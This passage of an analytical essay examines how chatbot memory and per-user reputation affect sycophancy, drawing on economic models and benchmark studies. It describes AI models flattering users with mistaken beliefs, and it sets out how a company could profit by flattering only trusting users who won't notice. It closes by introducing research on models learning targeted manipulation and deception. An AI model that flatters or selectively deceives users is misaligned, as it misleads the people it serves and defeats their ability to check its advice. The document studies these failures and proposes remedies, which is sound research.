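A brand's reputation can therefore restrain flattery that users recognise and dislike, but may reward flattery that they mistake for quality. In the example with the 80% claim, suppose the user also considers the possibility that the assistant agrees with everything, and starts by giving all three possibilities equal chances. If the assistant agrees with her, her belief that it is always right rises only from 33% to 35%. If it disagrees, her belief falls to 29%. The reputational advantage of agreeing is now six percentage points, compared with 33 when she didn't consider that possibility.

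A chatbot's manner affects whether users become suspicious when it agrees with them. In a study by Sun and Wang that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, agreement without flattering language increased people's trust in AI. Noshin and colleagues describe research in which agreement reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic or manipulative. Companies therefore have another reason to remove stock flattering phrases without making their assistants disagree more often.

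In the example with 1,000 users, flattery that passes for good advice earns the company more per user, because people recommend the assistant and return to it. It is also more profitable because fewer people notice anything to complain about. The threat of a scandal might still deter the company, but only if somebody can show users what they have missed.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, and recommend that regulators consider requiring tests for it before a model is released. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that market forces are unlikely to make AI advice much more distorting than it is now. Both could be right if companies have settled on a level of flattery that users find comfortable. Other users' opinions would then do little to protect Ana, since most of those users would be as satisfied as she was in the first week.

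Users could get some of the missing feedback by stating opposite opinions in two separate chats, as TechRadar's reporter did, even if nobody knows which opinion is right. If Ana had done this and the assistant had agreed with her both when she loved the plan and when she doubted it, she would have known on the first day that its agreement was very weak evidence about the plan.

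## How memory ties a reputation to one user

Stating opposite opinions in two chats is a fair test only if the second chat is independent of the first, and with memory switched on, it may not be. If Ana says in one chat that she loves the coffee cart plan, the software may save that. When she pretends to doubt the plan in a second chat, the model may already have a note that she loves it. Its answers are then partly tailored to Ana, so her opinion of the assistant is partly about a version that nobody else uses.

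### From an old conversation to a new one

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe three parts of a memory system: extraction, retrieval and formatting. With storage added, the process would work roughly like this for Ana:

1. A language model reads her conversation and extracts short notes, such as "Ana is planning a coffee cart".
2. The software stores the notes under her account, as a list, as linked facts in a database, or as a profile that it keeps rewriting.
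3. When she starts a new conversation, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant, or simply takes all of them.
4. It places those notes in the model's context, ahead of her message.

In the simplest design, the model's input is the full set of notes followed by the user's question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to work this way, based on instructions that people have extracted from the products. Some products can also search old conversations when a question calls for it.

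Extraction discards most of a conversation. Bensal and colleagues fed short conversations about moral dilemmas, with up to four turns for each speaker, into three commercial memory systems. One, Mem0, kept an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, totaling about 47 tokens, or perhaps 35 words. The systems tended to keep the user's claims and lose the assistant's corrections. If Ana's assistant had questioned her customer numbers in March, the note for April might still have read only "Ana expects 200 customers a day".

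### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

Users ask for very few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT records for research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes about 65 of them. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request in the user's message to save anything. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed less direct requests.

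The user's own words directly supported 84% of the notes, but 52% contained psychological information. One example the researchers give describes a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A similar note about Ana could lead a model to soften its criticism of her plan.

Dash and colleagues examined ChatGPT's explicit list of saved memories. OpenAI now calls this the legacy version and also offers a broader summary that the software keeps updating, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Anthropic made a different change in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would save short topic files during a chat, where it had previously summarised conversations afterwards. The three products compared as follows in late 2026:

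| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Topic files; on paid plans, searches of past chats | Past chats, saved information, connected Google apps |
| Default | Varies; the newer memory is off in regulated workspaces | On for individuals, off for organisations | On for past chats; users choose whether to connect apps |
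| Controls | Correct or delete items, or switch memory off | Edit or delete topics, pause or reset memory | Edit saved information, delete chats, switch personalisation off |
| Import | None described in OpenAI's memory guide | Pasted text | Pasted text or chat archives |

Anthropic excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects from Claude's memory unless the user opts in, and never stores some details, such as government ID numbers. Gemini's memory is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Users choose separately whether to connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, an option Google limited to adult subscribers in the United States earlier in 2026.

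Deleting a conversation doesn't always delete what the software saved from it. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. The same is true of Claude's newer memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Ana could delete the coffee-cart conversation out of embarrassment and still get replies that take the coffee cart into account.

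One user's notes can also influence the weights of later versions, which everyone shares. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off in settings.

### The assistant's record and the user's opinion

The assistant's reputation is Ana's opinion of it, including whether its advice was any good and whether she would rely on it again. Memory creates a record of Ana, which is easy to confuse with that reputation but isn't part of it. The record is stored on the company's servers and holds notes about her business, her preferences and perhaps her dislike of criticism.

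A user's opinion of an assistant and the assistant's record of the user can each exist without the other. Ana had an opinion of her first assistant, although it kept no record of her. If she distrusts an assistant that does keep one and resets its memory today, she will still distrust it tomorrow. She may also forget a conversation that the assistant has summarised and will use again next year.

The notes still matter to the reputation because they let the assistant follow up on earlier conversations. Suppose it tells Ana to count passers-by for a week before she signs a lease, and promises to ask about the result. A copy of the assistant can keep that promise in the next conversation only if it has a note of it, and Ana can then judge the assistant on whether it asks.

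Ana can also confront the assistant with what it told her before, but only if the software kept a record of it, such as a transcript. A note that she was planning a coffee cart won't show that the assistant called the plan strong. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats and cite the original conversation, and ChatGPT may list a past chat among the sources of a reply. With those features, Ana could ask why the assistant had praised her customer estimate, and the model would have its own words in context when it answered.

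This partly meets two of Hu and colleagues' conditions, iteration and memory. But the notes may outlast the model that helped write them, because when a company replaces that model, the new version receives the notes. The user who insisted that his companion was no longer Rui without GPT-4o had noticed this difference between the notes and the model.

The company also controls the record. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it gave them until 9 September 2026 to export their memories from the old one, in case something had been lost. If an organisation's owner turns Claude's memory off, the software deletes every member's notes at once.

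### Punishment by one customer or by all

Avner Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) suggests that if Ana decides the assistant has flattered her, the company's loss depends on whether others join her in punishing it. Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents overseas to sell their goods. An agent could easily keep the money. Under bilateral punishment, only the merchant he cheated stops hiring him, while under multilateral punishment, every merchant in the group does.

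Greif found evidence of the second kind of punishment in the traders' letters. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. Traders as far away as Sicily refused to deal with him until he paid compensation. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), arguing that the traders also relied on courts. Even if they are right, Greif's comparison of the two kinds of punishment holds as theory.

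A simplified version of his model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an honest agent keeps his job indefinitely at a wage W, and a dishonest one takes an amount α instead of that period's wage and loses his job. Let h be the chance in each later period that another merchant hires him, and δ, as before, the weight he gives the next period. If he earns nothing while unemployed, he stays honest when:

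W ≥ α × [1 − δ(1 − h)]

Suppose the agent could steal 100 and δ is 0.9. If no merchant will ever hire him again, h is zero and a wage of 10 keeps him honest. If only the cheated merchant shuns him and he has an even chance of finding another each period, the wage must be 55. Bilateral punishment can keep the agent honest, but the relationship has to be worth far more to him.

A developer that loses only Ana is in a better position than either agent, since it already has millions of other customers.

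In Greif's model, merchants who were never cheated have a selfish reason to join a boycott of an agent who cheated others. An agent whom everyone else shuns has little future income to protect, so he would demand a higher wage to stay honest. The merchants don't need to believe that his character is worse than anyone else's. Chatbot users have no such arrangement. Ana's neighbour leaves because he expects the treatment she got, and he has less reason to expect it if her treatment depended on notes about her.

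### Why a complaint becomes weaker evidence

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant flatters him, and then learns for certain that it flattered Ana. Let s be the probability that the two of them get the same treatment because it comes from something they share, such as the weights. Otherwise, each person's treatment is independent of the other's. His new estimate is:

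s + (1 − s) × 0.3

His estimate rises to 100% if everything is shared and to 65% if half is shared. If nothing is shared, it stays at 30%, and he learns nothing about his own assistant from her complaint.

In the earlier example with 1,000 users, ten people left because they noticed the flattery and 40 more left because of a public report. If that 40 shrinks in proportion to s, flattery becomes profitable once s falls below about 0.3. Nobody knows the real value of s, but the earlier experiment with user profiles suggests it isn't zero, since the results depended heavily on the model.

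Users also can't easily see what made their answers different. In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether notes from one part of a person's life affected answers about another, as when a detail about a user's schooling turns up in medical advice. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. That rate overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that would cause failures. But the results show that a strange answer can come from a note with no obvious connection to the question.

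ChatGPT can show a user some of the chats, files and emails that contributed to an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. ChatGPT removes the list when the user shares the conversation through a link. If Ana posted the link on Reddit as evidence of flattery, readers would see the praise but not the sources that contributed to it. Someone who tried her question in his own account and got a franker answer might conclude that she was exaggerating.

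### Testing an assistant that knows its user

Outside testers have the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher can ask a model version the same question a thousand times, but the answers only show how the assistant responds with an empty memory. Adding an invented profile brings the test closer to real use. Each test case in PersistBench has four to 16 notes, which human reviewers checked for plausibility. But with a real account, the assistant may also draw on years of conversations and a connected inbox, and the company's software selects which parts the model receives.

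Data donation partly gets round this. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Dash and colleagues relied on that right to get ChatGPT records they couldn't have collected from outside. An auditor could also put the same questions to a model with each donor's notes in turn, to see how far its advice varied with the notes. But donors are volunteers and may not resemble other users, and the test would miss anything the live product adds that isn't in the downloaded file.

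Users can run a smaller audit on their own accounts by comparing replies with and without personalisation. Gemini has let some users regenerate a reply without personalisation, and ChatGPT offers a temporary chat that ignores existing memories. If Ana's plan gets warm praise in her normal account and a list of doubts in an unpersonalised chat, the notes are a likely cause, but replies vary anyway, so she should repeat the comparison. The unpersonalised chat is also the closest thing to a version everybody shares, so complaints about it remain useful to other people, though it doesn't show how the assistant will respond to them after a year of notes.

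### One audience or two

Privacy also affects what a company has reason to tell each user. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) examines when a speaker's claims are credible to one listener in private, and when they are credible if two listeners hear the same claim. "Cheap talk" means claims that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't check.

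Suppose that Ana and a lender both want an assistant's assessment of her plan. The figures below are invented. Each one is the company's gain when that person believes the truth rather than the opposite:

| | Plan is strong | Plan is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 |
| Lender | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If only Ana reads the assessment, the company does better when the assistant calls a weak plan strong, because she enjoys the encouragement. If she understands this, she will ignore the praise. If only the lender reads it, the company does better when the assistant calls a strong plan weak, because the lender values caution, so the lender should ignore the warnings. But if both read the same assessment, the company does better when the assistant tells the truth, whether the plan is weak or strong, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

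A second audience can also make an assessment less trustworthy. Suppose the lender would reward the company for the truth about either kind of plan, by 1 if it is strong and 3 if it is weak, but the company now loses 4 if it disappoints Ana. The company would tell the lender the truth in private. In a joint assessment, though, being honest about a weak plan would leave the company worse off by 1 overall, so neither Ana nor the lender can trust what they read. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

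An assistant that gives everyone much the same answer is almost speaking in public, because a reporter or critic who asked the same question would hear roughly what it tells one user. The exchange is already partly private, since answers shift towards the opinions that users reveal, and memory makes it more so. That privacy can remove the pressure to be careful that comes from a critical audience, but it can also remove a reason to be bland. A company may hesitate to make its assistant blunt with millions of strangers, yet have no objection to bluntness with a user whose saved notes record that she asked for it.

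Farrell and Gibbons assume that listeners understand the speaker's incentives and discount claims accordingly. Ana took private praise at face value. Losing the second audience is worse for someone like her than their model implies, because she acts on the praise instead of ignoring it.

### The cost of leaving

Since other users have less reason to act on Ana's complaint, more depends on whether she herself would leave. Memory makes leaving harder because she would have to teach a new assistant about her business, her suppliers and how she likes things explained. Google acknowledged this difficulty when it was trying to win users from its rivals. In *Make the switch*, Google's announcement of its import tools, Sanglaji wrote that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

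Suppose a rival's franker advice would be worth $3 a month more to Ana, or $30 in total at the monthly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. If rebuilding her history with the rival would cost her $50 in time and effort, she stays, and the company can let its advice become up to $5 a month worse than the rival's before she leaves. If an import tool cuts that cost to $10, the margin shrinks to $1 a month.

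Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that AI companies may again use people's own data to trap them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) makes a similar comparison with social media, which people found hard to leave because their friends and personalised feeds were there. The context a chatbot has accumulated makes it hard to leave too.

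The main way to move memory between assistants is to copy and paste it. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about the user. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate notes. Gemini has a similar tool, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* also explains how to upload archives of whole conversations, up to 5 GB each.

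What users can bring into ChatGPT is less clear. TechRadar's *Claude hit me with a usage limit* mentions built-in import tools on all three platforms, but OpenAI's guide to memory doesn't describe one. Availability may also depend on location. Google's help page excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, although its post for British users announced the same tools in the UK.

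These methods only partly restore the user's threat to leave. The user relies on the old assistant for an accurate and complete list of its notes, and can't easily tell if something is missing. Anthropic calls its import feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Exporting a full archive avoids relying on that list, but it includes conversations the user would rather leave behind. The Center for Democracy and Technology has built a free tool, Selective Memory, that flags sensitive conversations so users can remove them first. It runs on the user's own computer but requires some technical skill.

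Common standards could make moving more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes a shared format for conversation histories, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable memory* proposes a store of personal context that the user controls and different assistants can consult. Under the Stanford proposal, Ana would have little to move, because no company would hold the only copy.

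Portability also helps reputation by making comparisons fairer. An assistant with a year of notes on Ana will often look better than a new one, even if the new one's model is more honest. If she gives both the same notes and asks both about the same plan, any difference in their answers will come mostly from the products themselves. But if one of the notes records that she takes criticism badly, the new assistant may soften its advice for the same reason as the old one. And easier switching helps only users who suspect something is wrong.

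### When the assistant feels like a partner

Users who do discover a failure may not blame the assistant they know well. In four studies of service failures, Huang, Laporte and colleagues (2025, *Falling out with AI-buddies*) found that people who treated an AI as a partner were more inclined than those who treated it as a servant to blame themselves. The researchers attribute this to "self-expansion", a sense that the AI has become an extension of oneself. If Ana thinks she and the assistant planned the coffee cart together, the cart's failure may feel like her own.

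Seeing the AI as a partner also made people less willing to use it again after the failure, because they felt less capable themselves. The company therefore loses the customer without getting a complaint that would help it find the fault. A developer that sees Ana cancel might reasonably conclude that she had given up on business, and have no reason to check how its model assesses business plans.

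Huang and colleagues studied relationship roles, not memory, so it is only a plausible guess that users are more likely to see an assistant as a partner if it remembers them. Shared history is part of being a partner. But drawing people's attention to the AI's ability to learn reduced the harmful effects, and memory is a visible sign of that ability. An assistant that recalled its earlier advice to Ana and admitted the mistake might direct some of the blame back to where it belonged.

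## What tests show about memory and flattery

In most tests, models became more agreeable when they had information about a user, although an assistant that remembered its advice to Ana could also use the record to correct itself. The size of the effect varies a great deal with the model, what the memory system keeps, and the software's instructions for using that information.

### Two weeks of real conversations

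Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini the text questions they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from budgeting to statistics.

The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday quarrels, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In one, a traveller stuck on a 17-hour layover takes a free hotel room and leaves a friend without a visa at the airport. Each model answered with no other context, and then with one of three kinds of text added:

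- unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, as long as the student's own;
- the student's real conversations;
- a memory profile of up to 20 sentences about the student's personality, which a model had distilled from those conversations.

An automated judge counted a reply as flattering if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The first column below gives the share of flattering replies with no context, and the others give the change in percentage points:

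| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No clear change | No clear change | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Jain and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Gemini's rise of 45 points takes it from 30% to roughly 75%, while a relative increase of 45% would take it to only about 44%. The figures are estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals, though the researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics.

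The unrelated conversations contained nothing about the student, yet they made three of the models more flattering. For Gemini, they account for most of the rise that the student's own conversations produced, so a long context may itself increase flattery. Length can't explain the much larger effect of the profile, which was short. The Llama result is less certain because long contexts often made that model produce nonsense. After the researchers removed those cases, only 17 of the 38 unrelated contexts remained.

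The ten quarrels are an imperfect test of flattery. ChatGPT had shortened the posts and removed personal details, and some of the people asking no longer seem clearly at fault. One, for example, just wants some quiet after work. The true rates of flattery may therefore be lower than the table suggests, but this doesn't explain why the rates rose, because every condition used the same quarrels.

GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its results suggest that a developer can prevent most of the effect. When the researchers analysed all the kinds of context together, they found a rise of about six points with a memory profile, which is small compared with Gemini's.

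Jain and colleagues also tested whether models repeat a user's politics back to them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration. Participants rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations matched their views. Giving the models participants' conversations made no clear difference overall. But explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to a participant's views when the model could describe those views very accurately, compared with when it couldn't infer them.

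This kind of mirroring isn't necessarily flattery. Many policies would correctly answer the question, so a conservative who reads about a conservative policy may have received a good explanation. The reply to the traveller is different, because approval may stop the user from apologising to a friend.

### When the notes preserve a mistake

The students' profiles described their personalities, but a memory system can also store a user's opinion about the question she asks next, and that opinion may be wrong. Bensal and colleagues built a set of tests called MIST to examine this. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, and had one language model play a user with a mistaken belief about each. In one conversation, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant politely explains that it pairs with thymine.

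Later, a model receives the original question in one of three ways: alone, after the full earlier conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system extracted from that conversation. To calculate the rate of flattery, Bensal and colleagues start with the questions that the model answers correctly when it sees them alone:

flattery rate = answers that switch to the user's mistaken choice / answers that were correct at first

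For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine: correct | Science and medicine: flattery rate | Moral dilemmas: correct | Moral dilemmas: flattery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
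| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the moral dilemmas correctly when given them alone. It switched to the user's view on about 11 of these when given the full conversation, and on about 78 when given Mem0's notes. Each dilemma has only two answers, so an accuracy of 55.7% is little better than guessing.

The other four models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's flattery rate on the moral dilemmas was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Kimi K2.5's rate rose almost 54 points, from 16.2% to 69.8%, which is more than the "up to 40% higher" in Bensal and colleagues' description of the effect.

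They attribute this mainly to extraction, which tends to lose the assistant's corrections. To test this explanation, they had the assistant either support the user's mistaken view in the earlier conversation or firmly disagree with it. With Mem0, this made almost no difference to later answers on the moral dilemmas (43.7% flattery after support, 42.1% after disagreement). With Zep, whose notes seem to retain more of what the assistant said, disagreement cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

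These results call for some caution. The users were language models, and human reviewers found the science conversations less convincing than real ones. The earlier conversation was always about the question that followed, which is much less common in ordinary use. All four authors work for Writer, an AI company, and they tested other companies' products without those companies' involvement. They used the default settings and plan to release their data and code, so others should be able to check the results.

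### When memory makes answers better

Notes can also help a model avoid a mistake. When the simulated user eventually accepted the assistant's correction, Mem0's flattery rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, and the other two systems' rates fell to about 6%. The notes apparently recorded that the user had changed their mind. If Ana had told an assistant with memory that her estimate was too high, its later advice would probably have been better, but she would first have needed a reason to doubt the estimate.

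Bensal and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user was right. On moral dilemmas that the model had first answered wrongly, it switched to the correct answer in 72–87% of cases, depending on how it received the earlier conversation. These percentages are rough because a model that gets 95% of the dilemmas right has only about ten wrong answers to correct. On science questions, where there were more mistakes, it switched to the correct answer around 40% of the time.

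Memory therefore seems to make models follow a user's beliefs, whether true or false. The cause may be a failure to treat notes as claims that might be wrong, rather than a tendency to please. The result for a mistaken user is the same either way, and it meets all three conditions for sycophancy that Li and colleagues proposed.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) found in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that personal details can even lead models to challenge users more when giving advice. They compared nine models' replies with and without a short description of an invented user, including age, job, education and personality. An automated judge decided which of the two replies had more of a given quality, so a score of 50% means the description made no difference.

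In answers to 250 requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. If Ana asked what to call her coffee cart, a reply that accepted her framing would suggest names, while one that challenged it might ask whether the street had enough customers. On this evidence, knowing something about her could make the assistant's tone softer and its advice more critical.

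The models behaved differently when they had a position to defend. Kelley and Riedl told each one to argue for a claim, such as that biofuels are a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and then had the user strongly disagree. The personalised replies were more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons. In a further check with one model, basic demographic facts alone produced the effect, but neutral text with no personal relevance did not. Replies were even more open when the description suggested that the user liked validation, as a note about Ana's dislike of criticism would.

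They also ran ten-round arguments between two copies of one model. Giving the defending copy a description of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. But it gave way more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, or pressed for something it wanted immediately at the expense of its own long-term goal. A model may therefore object less strongly than the evidence warrants when a user says she has worked on that street for years and knows its customers.

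Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role as an adviser when people ask for help and as something more like a peer in a debate. This is plausible, but they compared different sets of questions instead of putting the same question to a model in both roles. Also, only the debates had a user who openly disagreed. Ana asked for advice but also had a plan she loved, so it isn't clear whether her situation is closer to the advice or the debates.

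### Profiles and the instructions that come with them

Kelley and Riedl used 250 quarrels from the same Reddit forum and found that personal descriptions had no consistent effect on how models assigned blame. This seems to conflict with the study that used students' profiles, where a memory profile made two models far less likely to suggest that the user was at fault.

The instructions may explain much of this. Kelley and Riedl gave the models no guidance on using the descriptions, while Jain and colleagues' software told the model to infer the user's main personality traits from the profile and use them in its reply. A model could reasonably interpret such instructions as a request to tailor its answer to the user, even when the question is whether the user behaved badly. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the information about the user.

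MIST provides more direct evidence, because Bensal and colleagues varied the text and its introduction separately. On the moral dilemmas, the flattery rate was 31.2% when the software introduced the extracted notes as memories and 27.7% when it gave them a minimal introduction. For the full conversation, the rates were 21.4% and 12.6%. Extraction therefore increased flattery more than the introduction did, but presenting even a complete conversation as "memories" made the model more likely to side with the user.

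Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated two parts of memory that products often combine. One was a profile of ten attributes, such as age, job, health and preferences. The other was a set of earlier conversations that the software retrieved because they resembled the new question. Of the two, the profile is closer to a judgment of what sort of person the user is. They tested 13 models with neither part, with each alone, and with both, and report that the profile did more damage.

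The tests looked for three problems. Scores worsened by an average of 61.7% for sycophancy, 45.9% for bringing up irrelevant personal information, and 41.7% for leaving out useful options. The first figure is a change in score, not the share of replies that were flattering.

The third problem, which is easy to overlook, is that a model may keep leaving out useful options for certain kinds of people. To test for this, the researchers gave models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented users. They pooled the answers to see which options a model could have offered, then checked which useful ones it repeatedly left out for particular kinds of users. If a profile describes Ana as ambitious and short of money, for example, the assistant might never mention keeping her job and trying the cart at weekends. She would have no way of knowing that somebody else had received that suggestion.

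### How common the problem is

PersistBench reports by far the highest rates. In the flattery tests, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of notes that included a user's beliefs or self-image, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of the 200 tests.

These results don't mean that memory spoils nearly every answer in real products. As in their tests of irrelevant notes, the researchers had searched for combinations that would make models fail. They also ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was flattering. That is a fair way to measure whether a fault can occur, but a user like Ana usually reads only one answer. With one reply per test, the median failure rate falls to about 87%, and the rate for GPT-5.2, the best performer, falls from 59% to 36%.

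The comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute rates, because every model faced the same tests. Six people compared replies from eight of the models and ranked the models in much the same order as the automated judge did. In the tests, turning memory off reduced flattery substantially, so the questions alone didn't cause the failures.

PersistBench also has 100 tests in which the notes are helpful. GPT-4o resisted irrelevant notes better than most models, but it failed to make full use of relevant ones in 53% of these tests. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of them but failed all 200 flattery tests. A company could reduce flattery by making its assistant ignore what it knows about users, but that would remove most of the benefit of memory.

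### Changing what the assistant remembers

The most promising remedies preserve more of the original conversation. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 with GPT-5.2, and checked each one against a separate test of how well the model recalled facts from long conversations:

| Change to Mem0 | Flattery rate on moral dilemmas | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
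| Warning that notes may contain mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Storing the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replacing the notes with a summary | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, so brevity alone doesn't cause the flattery. Whether the shortened version includes the assistant's side of the exchange matters more. Even with the summaries, the rate of flattery was about twice as high as with the full conversation.

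Neither of the two best methods is ready for a real product. The researchers got Mem0 to store the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's, so the notes could record a mistake and its correction as two conflicting opinions held by the user. A better version would record who said what. The summaries could not update old information, so contradictions would accumulate. If Ana changed her estimate in June, both numbers might remain.

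To filter out irrelevant notes, Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose which notes to pass on. This reduced the misuse of irrelevant notes from 50% to 31% but left flattery almost unchanged, presumably because the notes that cause flattery are often relevant. When Ana asks about her business plan, for example, a sensible filter would pass on the note about her belief in 200 customers a day.

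At the strictest setting, passing on only the notes whose wording closely matched the question cut the flattery failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful notes from 20% to 97%. Careful instructions achieved a better balance. The best ones told the model to judge each note's relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as established facts.

An assistant could also compare its answers with and without memory before replying, as Jain and colleagues suggest. If it found Ana's plan strong only when it had her profile, it could tell her so or offer both answers. Otherwise, she could make this comparison only by switching memory off herself. Jain and colleagues also propose showing users which remembered details influenced an answer and letting them choose how much to personalise it.

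A company can make these changes without retraining its model, so it could respond to complaints about memory faster than to complaints about the weights. The company that runs the memory system may not be the one that trained the model. A bank that built an assistant on another company's model could decide what to save about Ana and how to introduce it, so if this kind of flattery lost it customers, it could fix part of the problem itself.

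### What would show that a model had learned to flatter

All of these studies left the models' weights alone, so they can't tell us whether training had rewarded flattery because flattered users came back.

Neither the differences between models nor OpenAI's remark about memory settles the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have reacted strongly to profiles because its training rewarded answers that users liked, or because it had learned to follow instructions about personalisation too literally.

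Researchers would have to change the training to test whether models learn to flatter in order to retain users. They could train identical copies of one model on repeated conversations with the same group of users, with only some copies seeing notes about each user. Within each set of copies, the reward could depend on whether the individual user returned, on how many users returned overall, or only on whether the advice was accurate.

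The researchers would then stop training and give every copy the same questions, once with notes and once without. Because the contexts would be identical, consistent differences in flattery would have to come from training. If the copies trained on individual users' returns flattered more even without notes, they would have learned a general habit that affected new users too. If they flattered more only when notes described somebody who liked praise, they would have learned to flatter selectively.

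The experiment would also need some users who return because the advice is frank. If every user preferred praise, we couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to bring people back from one that had only learned to flatter. With both kinds of user, the first model would praise some people and correct others, while the second would praise everyone.

The timing of the reward would matter as well. Ana was happy with her assistant for months, so a reward for her returning the next day would have favoured praise, while a reward for her still being a customer a year later might have favoured a warning about her customer numbers. Researchers would have to test both, which would be much quicker with simulated users. But the results would depend on how accurate the simulation was, so researchers would first need to know how real people react when praise turns out to be wrong.

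## Whether per-user reputation encourages or restrains learned flattery

When a company has to treat all its users alike, the attentive ones protect the rest, as 30 of the 1,000 users did in the earlier example. Memory can remove that protection, because a model that can tell users apart may learn to be frank with careful users and praise those who never check. But memory also lets a user judge an assistant on a year of advice instead of one pleasant conversation, which gives the company a reason to make the advice good.

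### Flattering only the users who won't notice

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 users each have a 0.01 probability of noticing flattery, as before, while the other 100 are more trusting and each have a probability of 0.0002. Flattery still brings in $2 per flattered user, and if anyone notices, 5% of all users leave, which costs the company $4,500.

| Whom the company flatters | Gain | Chance that someone notices | Expected loss |
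|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $2,000 | Over 99.9% | About $4,500 |
| Only the 100 trusting users | $200 | About 2% | About $90 |

The company loses money if it flatters everyone but profits if it flatters only the trusting users, because it then avoids nearly everybody who could start a scandal. A scandal would still cost just as much. A little outside scrutiny could restore the deterrent. If a researcher or journalist had a separate 3% chance of exposing the practice, the expected loss would rise to about $220, slightly more than the gain.

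A larger company would find selective flattery harder to hide. With a million users in the same proportions, about 20 of the 100,000 trusting users would notice. If one in a hundred people who notice writes about it publicly, the chance of at least one report is about 18%. If 5% of all users then left, the expected loss would be about $800,000, four times the $200,000 gain. However, users who have always had frank advice have little reason to leave. If only 5% of the trusting users left, the expected loss would be about $80,000, and selective flattery would be profitable again.

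### An early experiment with gullible users

Selective flattery works only if the model can identify the trusting users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this from users' ratings. This early study used a small model and simulated users.

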